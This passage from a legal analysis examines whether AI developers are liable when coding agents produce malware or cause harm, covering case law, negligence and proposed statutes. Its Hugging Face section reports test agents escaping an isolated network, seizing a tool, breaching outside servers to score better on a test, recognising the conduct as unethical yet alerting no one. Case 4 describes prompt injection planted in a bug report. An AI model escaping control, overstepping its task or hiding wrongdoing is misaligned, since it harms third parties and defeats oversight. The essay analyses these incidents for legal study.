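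The Supreme Court threw out the verdict. Justice Thomas wrote for the Court that a provider is liable for its customers' piracy "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as Grokster did, or that the service was tailored to infringement, meaning that it had no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. The Court reasoned in part that Congress usually imposes secondary liability expressly when it wants it, and the Copyright Act does not expressly impose it.

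According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the Supreme Court's decision appears to reject the test lower courts had been using, under which a defendant was liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, expects the decision to protect AI companies, among others, from claims over their users' infringement.

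Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule too narrow. She would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone, may be liable even if he hopes that nobody will be shot. Cox was not liable under this approach because it knew only which connection had been used, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

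The disagreement matters for malware because *Cox* binds courts only on copyright. A dental practice suing a developer for helping an extortionist would usually rely on state tort law, which state courts develop. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a person is liable for giving substantial help to someone they know is committing a wrong. Sotomayor's approach is closer to that rule than Thomas's is.

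### Japan's Winny case

Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, released a file-sharing program called Winny in 2002. Prosecutors charged him with assisting two users who had shared copyrighted works. The Kyoto District Court convicted him in 2006 and fined him 1.5 million yen. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009, holding that a software provider is guilty only if he encourages people to use the program illegally.

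Japan's Supreme Court upheld Kaneko's acquittal in 2011 on different grounds. It held that a provider who encourages no one to infringe can still be guilty in either of two situations. In the first, the provider knows of a specific infringement that someone is about to commit and accepts it. In the second, it is highly likely that more than an exceptional few of the people who obtain the program will use it to infringe, and the provider knows and accepts this. The majority thought widespread infringement with Winny had been highly likely, but it upheld the acquittal because the evidence did not show that Kaneko had realised and accepted this, and he had told users not to share files illegally.

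Under this test, liability depends heavily on the proportion of users who commit crimes. The developer of a mainstream coding agent is probably not liable, since most of its customers write ordinary software. Someone who retrains a model to refuse nothing and releases it on a forum for thieves is probably liable, even if he never suggests a crime.

### Suppliers who lost

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments a spyware program called Pegasus. In 2019, NSO's customers targeted about 1,400 users of WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta. WhatsApp sued NSO under the CFAA and California's computer-crime statute, and for breach of its terms of service. Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable before trial in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages.

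Hamilton found the punitive damages excessive that October and reduced them to $4 million, though she also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

Enforcing the ban has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over new attacks, in a dispute over 23 accounts (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*). Meta would not disclose the technical markers it had used to link the accounts to NSO. Hamilton refused in October because WhatsApp had relied only on one Meta investigator's testimony and had not supplied the required "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Two weeks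 earlier, another judge had dismissed a separate suit by journalists at the Salvadoran news organisation El Faro, whose phones had been infected with Pegasus. The journalists intend to appeal (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*).

NSO lost to WhatsApp because of its own conduct. It studied WhatsApp's software, built a way to send malicious messages through WhatsApp's servers, and set up accounts for that purpose. WhatsApp argued that a customer had to do little more than enter the target's phone number. The court therefore did not need to decide how much a supplier must know about its customers' plans.

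Tornado Cash mixes many people's cryptocurrency to make payments hard to trace. American prosecutors charged one of its founders, Roman Storm, in 2023, alleging that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $1 billion through it. Storm's lawyers argued that the core software ran by itself on a public blockchain and nobody could alter it or shut it down. Prosecutors replied that Storm and his partners ran the website most customers used, profited from it, and kept it going after learning that some of those customers were criminals.

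In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an illegal money-transmitting business, on the theory that he had helped move funds he knew to be criminal. The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions, which left prosecutors free to try those charges again. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said publicly that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. The case is a weak precedent for coding agents because the offence Storm was convicted of applies only to moving money, but it does show that a jury may consider the business founders built around their software, and not just the software itself.

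The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sued CyberSpy Software in 2008. The company sold RemoteSpy, a program that recorded everything typed on a computer, and advertised it as an undetectable way to spy on anyone. It showed buyers how to disguise the program as a harmless email attachment, such as a photograph. The stolen information went to CyberSpy's servers, where buyers logged in to read it. A 2010 settlement let the company keep selling the program but required it to warn buyers that misuse might be illegal, take steps to prevent misuse, and stop helping buyers disguise the program.

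Staying involved after the sale does not by itself make a supplier liable. Cox and Twitter ran their services continuously, and they won. The cases differ in what the continuing work was for. NSO sent the attacks, CyberSpy stored what its customers stole and coached them in deceiving victims, and Grokster answered questions about pirated films. Cox provided the same service to subscribers who pirated music as to those who didn't. Marketing matters for a similar reason, since advertising secret surveillance is evidence of what a company expects its customers to do. Storm falls between these two groups, which may be why his jury could not agree on every charge.

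### The Rytr order and its withdrawal

The Commission once tried to apply the CyberSpy approach to generative AI. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce dozens of kinds of text, including customer reviews. In September 2024 the Commission alleged that users could enter a few words and receive a detailed review with claims they had never made, and that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews. It accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive consumers. Rytr agreed to an order, made final that December, that prohibited it from offering any service for generating reviews.

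Two of the five commissioners dissented. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman a month later, objected to condemning a tool because someone might use it for fraud, when the complaint identified no published false review generated by Rytr's software. In December 2025 the Commission set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not alleged a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, in keeping with the Trump administration's AI policy.

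The withdrawal suggests that the current Commission will not pursue the developer of a general-purpose agent just because some users make malware with it. The withdrawal does not bind courts or state attorneys general, and a later Commission could return to its earlier position. The CyberSpy settlement is also easy to distinguish from the Rytr order, because CyberSpy promoted secret spying, whereas Rytr offered a feature that an honest shopper might use to tidy up a real review.

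### Whether malware is protected speech

A developer might also argue that computer code is speech, so the US First Amendment bars courts from punishing the company for it. The argument comes from a 1990s dispute in which Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government treated it as a weapon and required an export licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 1999 that source code written by a person can be protected expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

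*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is less helpful to developers. Eric Corley's hacker magazine posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that the code was speech, because programmers can read and learn from it. But the court also held that Congress could regulate what code makes a computer do without suppressing the ideas in it. It upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program or linking to it.

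Neither court had to consider text that a machine wrote. A federal judge in Florida did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son became attached to a chatbot and killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold at that stage that the replies were speech, and she let most of the claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

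Even if model output is speech, the defence looks weak for working malware. Under *Corley*, the government can regulate what a program does, such as encrypting a dentist's files. A federal appeals court also rejected a speech defence in 1997, in a suit against the publisher of a printed manual for contract killers, which a murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Speech protection may matter more where an agent explains a vulnerability to a researcher without running any code, since a ban on that would restrict the exchange of knowledge.

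### Whether Section 230 covers text a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main American safe harbour for online services. It bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". A forum is therefore generally not liable for a member's defamatory post.

The protection applies only if someone else created the material. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a user types one sentence and receives several hundred lines of working ransomware, it is hard to say that the model's developer had no part in creating the program. Developers can reply that the user asked for it and that the model learned from text other people wrote. This reply is stronger when the model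 repeats a program from a public website almost word for word.

The Supreme Court has not settled whether Section 230 protects text that an AI system generates. The ABA Journal's *SCOTUS sidesteps Section 230 case after absolving Twitter of liability* reports that the Court declined to interpret the statute in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a companion to *Twitter v. Taamneh*, because the underlying claim appeared so weak. During argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that generating text goes beyond selecting other people's material and would not be protected.

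Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, takes a similar position. He compares AI summaries to a newspaper, which is responsible for its own words, rather than to a phone company, which carries other people's. He cites a German court that held Google liable in June 2026 for errors in its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users could check the answers themselves. That ruling concerned false statements under German law, and it may not survive an appeal. Its reasoning would still make it harder for a developer to argue that its agent's code is somebody else's.

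Section 230 is also harder to use as a defence for coding agents, because it protects a service from being treated as a publisher, and an agent that logs in to a hospital's server and deletes files has not published anything. The statute has an exception for federal criminal law, so it would be no defence to a CFAA prosecution.

### How far a coding agent resembles a video recorder

In Sony, the Court relied on the fact that the company had no further contact with most buyers after selling them the machine. It distinguished earlier cases in which the defendant had a continuing relationship with the infringer and could control what the infringer did. A developer that runs a coding agent on its own servers has such a relationship with its users. It receives each instruction, its model writes the program, and it can refuse the next step or close the account.

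The developer may also know much more than Cox did. A piracy notice identified a household's connection, but a conversation with an agent records what one account holder asked for, and often why. Sotomayor sided with Cox because it lacked this kind of knowledge, but a developer would largely have it if the user said he wanted to lock a dental practice's files and demand money.

Another point in *Taamneh* favours victims. The Court observed that judges have often weighed knowledge and assistance together, so that more of one makes up for less of the other. Twitter gave ISIS very little help with the nightclub attack, whereas an agent that writes, tests and debugs ransomware gives the extortionist most of what he needs. A court that applied this balancing might accept weaker proof of a developer's knowledge than of a platform's.

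Defenders of the view reply that a company can store a conversation without knowing what it says. A popular agent handles far more conversations than any staff could read, and a court may see the company as similar to Twitter, which was aware in general that criminals were among its users. Defenders can also cite a 2008 federal appeals court ruling on remote video recorders, which the cable company Cablevision kept in its own building and customers used from home to record programmes. The court held that the customer made each copy because he pressed the button, even though Cablevision owned and ran the equipment. Defenders can argue by the same logic that a user who asks an agent for ransomware is the one who makes it.

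The comparison with Cablevision is only partly convincing. Cablevision's customer chose a programme and received an exact copy, whereas an agent's user may not understand any of the code he receives. In 2014 the Supreme Court also held that Aereo, which streamed television from thousands of small antennas, itself performed the programmes, even though its system did nothing until a customer clicked.

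The reply about general knowledge is stronger, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly accepted versions of it. It protects a developer that has never learned of a particular user's plan, but it is much less persuasive once an employee has read the conversation and decided to leave the account open. *Cox* might still protect the company against a copyright claim, but the ordinary law of aiding and abetting might not protect it against other claims. Courts have not settled whether a warning from an automated filter counts as the company's knowledge if no person reads the flagged conversation. If it does not, a developer could stay ignorant by having nobody review the warnings, although the Supreme Court held in a 2011 patent case that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to knowing it.

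The analogy is closest for open-weight models, because their developers have no more control over a downloaded copy than Sony had over a video recorder after selling it.

### The five cases

On this view, if the developer in case 1 did not know what the man was planning, it owes the dental practice nothing. Training the agent to refuse such requests helps the developer's defence, as Cox's warnings helped Cox. If an employee had read the man's plan and the developer had kept serving him, most people who hold this view would accept that a court could find that it had knowingly helped him.

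The developer is in a better position in case 2, because its agent wrote a password tester for an authorised purpose and did nothing to help the former colleague who stole a copy.

Case 3 does not fit the theory, because secondary liability requires helping a wrongdoer, and nobody intended the break-in. The developer could still face a claim that it built or supplied the agent carelessly. A defender of this view who wants the developer to escape that claim too needs an argument beyond the decisions on aiding and abetting.

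Case 4 has a wrongdoer, the outsider who hid instructions in the bug report. Neither the retailer nor the developer knew about him or wanted him to succeed, so neither is liable for helping him. Section 230 would be a doubtful defence for either because, although the outsider supplied the instructions, the agent wrote and ran the program that took the card numbers.

The developer in case 5 has the strongest defence, provided that the model has substantial lawful uses and the company did not promote it for spying. The answer would be different for someone who altered the model so that it was good for little except malware and then offered it to stalkers.

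## The view that developers are liable when their safeguards are unreasonable

On this view, a developer should pay for harm that reasonable safeguards would have prevented, whether a criminal customer caused it or an agent did so unasked. A developer with reasonable safeguards should pay nothing, even if someone got past them. A developer that knew nothing about a crime may still have been careless, for example by skipping a test, leaving its monitoring unattended, or running a dangerous model on a network nobody had checked.

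One argument for this rule is that the developer controls most of the precautions. It decides what a model learns to refuse, who may open an account and whether anyone monitors the agents, while the dental practice in case 1 can do little except keep backups. The rule also doesn't require proof of intent, so it can apply to case 3, where nobody intended a break-in. Courts can apply it without a new statute. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

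A claimant in negligence has to prove that the developer owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. Each of these can be hard to prove in claims over malware.

### Duty and other people's crimes

Anyone whose own activity puts others in physical danger generally owes them reasonable care. That rule fits well when a developer runs an agent itself and releases it on a hospital's network. The case is different when the developer's customer commits a crime, because American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person.

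Courts make an exception for certain relationships. In 1969 a student at Berkeley killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university therapist that he intended to. The California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a therapist who learns, or should have learned, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In a similar case, British Columbia is suing OpenAI, alleging that the company failed to report a ChatGPT user's violent activity before he carried out a mass school shooting, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Developers differ from therapists and have millions of customers, but the comparison with *Tarasoff* would be harder for the company to reject if an employee had read a conversation in which the man in case 1 named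 the dental practice.

Courts also impose a duty on a defendant whose own conduct made the crime more likely. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let employees sue UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, after hackers stole the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees and thieves used some of it to file false tax returns. UPMC had required the employees to provide the data and, they alleged, stored it on an internet-connected system without adequate protection, so the hackers' crime did not excuse it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports a related claim about the tool itself. A woman suing OpenAI over a stalker alleges that the model let her former boyfriend produce convincing false reports about her faster and in greater volume than he could have otherwise.

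Developers will cite *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court looked for a relationship that put the defendant in the best position to prevent the harm, and found none between a manufacturer and a gunman separated from it by several sales. It was also wary of liability to an almost unlimited class of victims. That concern applies fully to coding agents, but the lack of a relationship is a much weaker defense for a developer that runs the agent on its own servers and deals with the user at every step.

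OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where the state Supreme Court held in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a claimant must first show either a special relationship or that the defendant helped create the danger. If the claimant does, the court then considers whether policy reasons justify limiting the duty. Lawyers in case 1 would therefore argue first about whether the agent helped create the danger or the company simply failed to stop a criminal. When the agent has written the whole ransomware program, the claimant seems to have the stronger argument, but no American appeals court has decided the question.

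### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

The classic statement of the test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is careless to skip a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

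Suppose round-the-clock monitoring of a test network would cost a developer $2 million a year. Without it, there is a one-in-ten chance each year that agents will escape and do $50 million of damage, so the expected loss is $5 million a year. If monitoring would prevent every escape, skipping it is careless. If it would catch only one escape in three, it would save about $1.7 million a year, so the developer could reasonably spend the money on something else. Courts rarely have numbers like these, but juries weigh the same considerations more loosely.

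The burden of a safeguard includes the legitimate work it blocks as well as its financial cost. A filter that blocks every request mentioning passwords would stop some criminals but also many administrators. Hugging Face bore some of this burden when filters on commercial models blocked its staff's requests for help analysing the attack on its own servers. A developer can fairly ask a jury to count this lost work as part of the burden.

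Industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but not conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then. Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer cannot defend weak monitoring just by showing that its competitors' monitoring was equally weak.

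A company's own documents are often the most important evidence. If its policy required staff to review an alarm within an hour and nobody looked for a week, the claimant does not need an expert to explain what would have been reasonable. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for its two Astra models would also count, because the size of the danger affects how much care is reasonable.

### The safeguard that was missing

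To prove causation in negligence, the dental practice has to show that a reasonable safeguard would probably have prevented the attack, which is harder than showing that the agent wrote the ransomware. Suppose the developer failed to check its customers' identities. The extortionist might have passed a check under a borrowed name, in which case the failure made no difference. The practice has a much stronger case if an automated filter flagged his conversation two days before the attack and nobody read the warning, because closing the account might have stopped him. The developer can still argue that he would have taken the half-finished program to an open-weight model.

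Causation is easier to prove when an agent acts alone. An agent with no route out of its test network cannot damage an outside server, and there is no user who will look for another way to do it.

### Losses that are only financial

In negligence cases, courts readily award compensation for injuries and damaged property, but they often refuse it for a loss of money alone. Lawyers call this the economic loss rule. After a gas storage site at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, leaked for about four months from October 2015, thousands of residents moved out temporarily and local shops lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the shops could not recover their lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. One reason for the rule is that financial losses spread from a shop to its suppliers,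 and then to their suppliers, with no obvious stopping point.

Most harm from malware is financial. A victim pays for investigators, replaces passwords, rebuilds servers and loses sales while its systems are down. Courts have disagreed, mainly in insurance disputes, about whether erased or scrambled data counts as damaged property. If it does not, a dental practice hit by malware may be unable to recover much in negligence, even from a plainly careless developer. A patient injured because a hospital's systems failed would not face this obstacle.

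The rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss varies a good deal between states. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court allowed such a claim because UPMC's duty to protect the data existed independently of any contract. California makes exceptions for some special relationships, such as one in which the defendant's work was meant to benefit the claimant. The owner of a server attacked by an agent would struggle to qualify if they had no relationship with the developer.

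Statutes on computer intrusion are more generous to victims than negligence law. The CFAA's definition of "loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data, although a civil claimant usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Victims therefore have a strong reason to accuse a developer of hacking instead of carelessness, even though intent is hard to prove.

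### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known example of alleged carelessness involves a developer's own tests rather than a criminal customer. In 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model could hack. It ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its public models from doing high-risk cyber work, and relied on an isolated network to contain the agents. That network still had one connection the agents could exploit, through an internal software tool.

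Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the timeline alleged in one of the lawsuits, which relies largely on reports by OpenAI and the research group METR. The agents reached the internet by 26 May and took full control of the internal tool a month later. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. On 10 and 11 July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. They obtained confidential information, including passwords and keys for its live systems, and within 13 hours had administrator-level control of several groups of its servers. The agents apparently wanted data that would help them score better on the test. Some recognised in their written reasoning that their actions were unethical and outside their task, but none tried to alert a person.

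Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source only some days later. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish 2026), an early summary by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, dates the agents' escape to 9 July, two days before they reached Hugging Face's live systems. The earlier date of 26 May is much worse for OpenAI, because the company would then have had more than six weeks to notice the escape.

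Removing the filters was probably not careless in itself. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers have to let it attempt dangerous tasks, and the UK's AI Security Institute disabled safeguards in its tests for the same reason. But once OpenAI had removed one safeguard, it needed the others to work. OpenAI would find it harder to defend the connection that gave agents a way out, the weeks in which nobody stopped them, and the two-day pause before testing resumed on a network that agents had already compromised.

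After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own test records and found that several of its models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models that they had no internet access. The two companies' alleged failings differ, although Cohen and colleagues describe their disclosures together. Anthropic had apparently not checked that its test environments were closed off, whereas OpenAI allegedly continued after agents had found a way out.

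### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses, carry out attacks by themselves and behave deceptively to complete a task, and that it tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The company had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

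California sued for unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence, although these are the facts a claimant would use to prove negligence. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled users and the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring that it did not maintain. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the safe use of a highway. The Attorney General argues that everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer is now in danger and should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments.

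Public nuisance claims over dangerous products have a mixed record. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld liability against three companies over lead paint, which they or their predecessors had promoted for use inside homes despite knowing that it was poisonous. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company had no control over its drugs after selling them. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it lacked control, since it was running the agents itself. It may do better by arguing that an attack on one company's servers did not interfere with any right of the general public.

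*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, an order to end the danger, and the surrender of improper gains. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each incident counts as one violation, 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI $200,000, a small sum for a company of its size. But California courts can count misleading statements instead, so OpenAI's promises about safety could cost it more than the intrusions. In 2022 an appeals court counted individual deceptive communications when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic implants.

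*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The company also points out that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof that earlier precautions were careless, so OpenAI can make such improvements without admitting fault. *The T.J. Hooper* weakens the argument about other developers, although that argument may persuade a judge that the state should regulate the whole industry instead of suing one company.

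Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined in November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Besides the Hugging Face attack, it lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

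### A nonprofit's lawsuit under California's hacking law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September, alleging that the company violated the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, California's counterpart to the CFAA. The act applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to do so. LASST also accuses OpenAI of introducing a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code, into Hugging Face's systems.

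LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI appears to be the first public one to seek to hold a developer liable for harm by its own runaway agents, according to a CNBC report cited in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. The complaint cites California's ban on the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. That ban stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must still prove separately that someone at OpenAI knew about the access. LASST argues that the company knew its agents were out of control before the July attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The pause on 5 July will probably matter a great deal because it suggests that somebody had seen a problem, though not necessarily that they expected an attack on an outside company.

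LASST also has to show that it can sue. Under the computer-access statute, only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can bring a civil claim, and Hugging Face has not sued. LASST therefore relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to have lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the break-in. This argument has some support, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

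The group is not seeking damages. Among other things, it wants an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. Such an order might achieve little if the problem is access that nobody at the company notices. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

No court has yet ruled on California's or LASST's allegations. Both also concern a company's own tests. OpenAI chose the model, removed the filters, set the task and ran the computers, so there is no criminal customer whose choice might break the chain of causation. A ruling against OpenAI would therefore help the supplier in case 3 much more than the dental practice in case 1.

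### Whether recklessness is enough under the CFAA

Some lawyers think the CFAA, the federal hacking law, already covers careless developers. One part of it applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and as a result "recklessly causes damage". Cohen and colleagues argue that a prosecutor or civil claimant could call it reckless to give a highly capable model a hacking task, switch off its safeguards and leave it with any route to the internet. They advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, the risks they considered and who approved it. The advice is sensible, but such a record could also help a claimant prove that the company knew the danger.

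Supporters of this view rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program in November 1988 that copied itself across the early internet. He wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention, but he misjudged its speed, and machines at universities and military sites crashed or stopped responding. Morris argued that he had not intended any damage. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. A person can therefore be guilty because of a program that continues to spread after he has lost control of it.

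In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a remote software update caused unintended damage to a customer's car. A federal court in Georgia allowed a CFAA claim to proceed, finding that the customer had adequately alleged intent. The ruling came early in the case, when courts assume the claimant's factual allegations are true.

Neither decision seems to apply to the Hugging Face break-in. Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche wanted its update to reach its customers' cars, so in both cases the access was deliberate and only the damage was unexpected. OpenAI did not want its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. *Morris* further weakens the case for prosecution, because the court explained that Congress had replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 to concentrate on people who clearly meant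 to enter someone else's files.

A prosecutor could try to show that employees were practically certain the agents would break out again and went ahead anyway, or that they deliberately avoided finding out. Either would bring carelessness closer to intent, but proving it would take far stronger evidence than a badly isolated network. Showing that the agents acted deliberately would not be enough, because a company's criminal intent ordinarily comes from the people who work for it, and an agent is not one of them. A civil claimant would also have to get around the CFAA's exclusion for negligent software design, perhaps by arguing that OpenAI was at fault for how it ran a test, not for how it designed a product.

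### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to close this gap. It would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

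According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA and set different liability standards for operators and developers. An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against both, including for conspiracy and attempt.

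The developer's standard is much easier for prosecutors to meet. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and the developer of a leading coding agent could hardly deny knowing that it can hack. Almost everything would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That question is familiar in civil cases but is a more troubling basis for a prison sentence, which Murphy says executives could face. Before introducing the bill, Hawley described it as covering "reckless" design, and a recklessness standard would at least require prosecutors to show that someone was aware of the danger.

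Hawley chaired the 30 September hearing at which Ohm testified. Hawley compared agents to other products and said the makers of a recklessly made one should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. Ohm supported using state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers. He also saw a role for criminal law, but warned that hacking statutes may fail because they require proof of intent and Congress wrote them for human offenders. He noted that no law requires AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or an adversary misuses them. Ohm would go beyond negligence and hold developers strictly liable.

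Other witnesses gave reasons to worry about harm beyond lost money. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 logins there. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, recommended making evaluations compulsory during development and preserving agents' written reasoning. Such records would help a court establish what an agent did and what its developer could have seen.

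In Roll Call's account, the opposition came from Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, who stressed the need to keep up with China. Their concern is relevant to the burden in Hand's formula, since a safeguard that slows research imposes a larger burden. It is less convincing as an objection to negligence in general, because a court can consider that burden when it decides what was reasonable.

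Two other federal proposals would affect negligence claims. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue a developer whose failure to take reasonable care harmed them, according to Reason's critical article *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This would matter for malware because victims have usually never used the developer's product or agreed to its terms.

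### The five cases

In case 1, the developer is liable if it owed the dental practice a duty and a reasonable safeguard would probably have stopped the extortionist. A developer that trained its agent to refuse requests for ransomware, tested those refusals and acted on warnings should win, even though this user found a way around them. A developer that left a clear warning unread for days may well lose. The practice would still have to convince the court that its locked files were damaged property or that it could recover for financial loss.

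The developer owes nothing in case 2. Its agent wrote a password tester for a consultant who had permission to use it, and no reasonable safeguard would have revealed that a former colleague would later steal a copy.

The view fits Case 3 best because published tests have shown developers that agents sometimes attack systems outside their task. The supplier would need to show that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this, such as testing for it or making the agent stop at a password it had no permission to bypass. The software company that ran the agent may share the blame if it set the task without limits. But the agent only copied a file, so the supplier's loss may be purely financial.

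Case 4 involves hidden instructions, a well-known danger for any agent that reads text from strangers. A developer that did nothing to make its agent resist them, or did not warn the retailer, could be at fault. No known safeguard blocks every such attack, so the theft alone would not prove that the developer was careless. Customers whose banks refunded the stolen money would have little left to claim.

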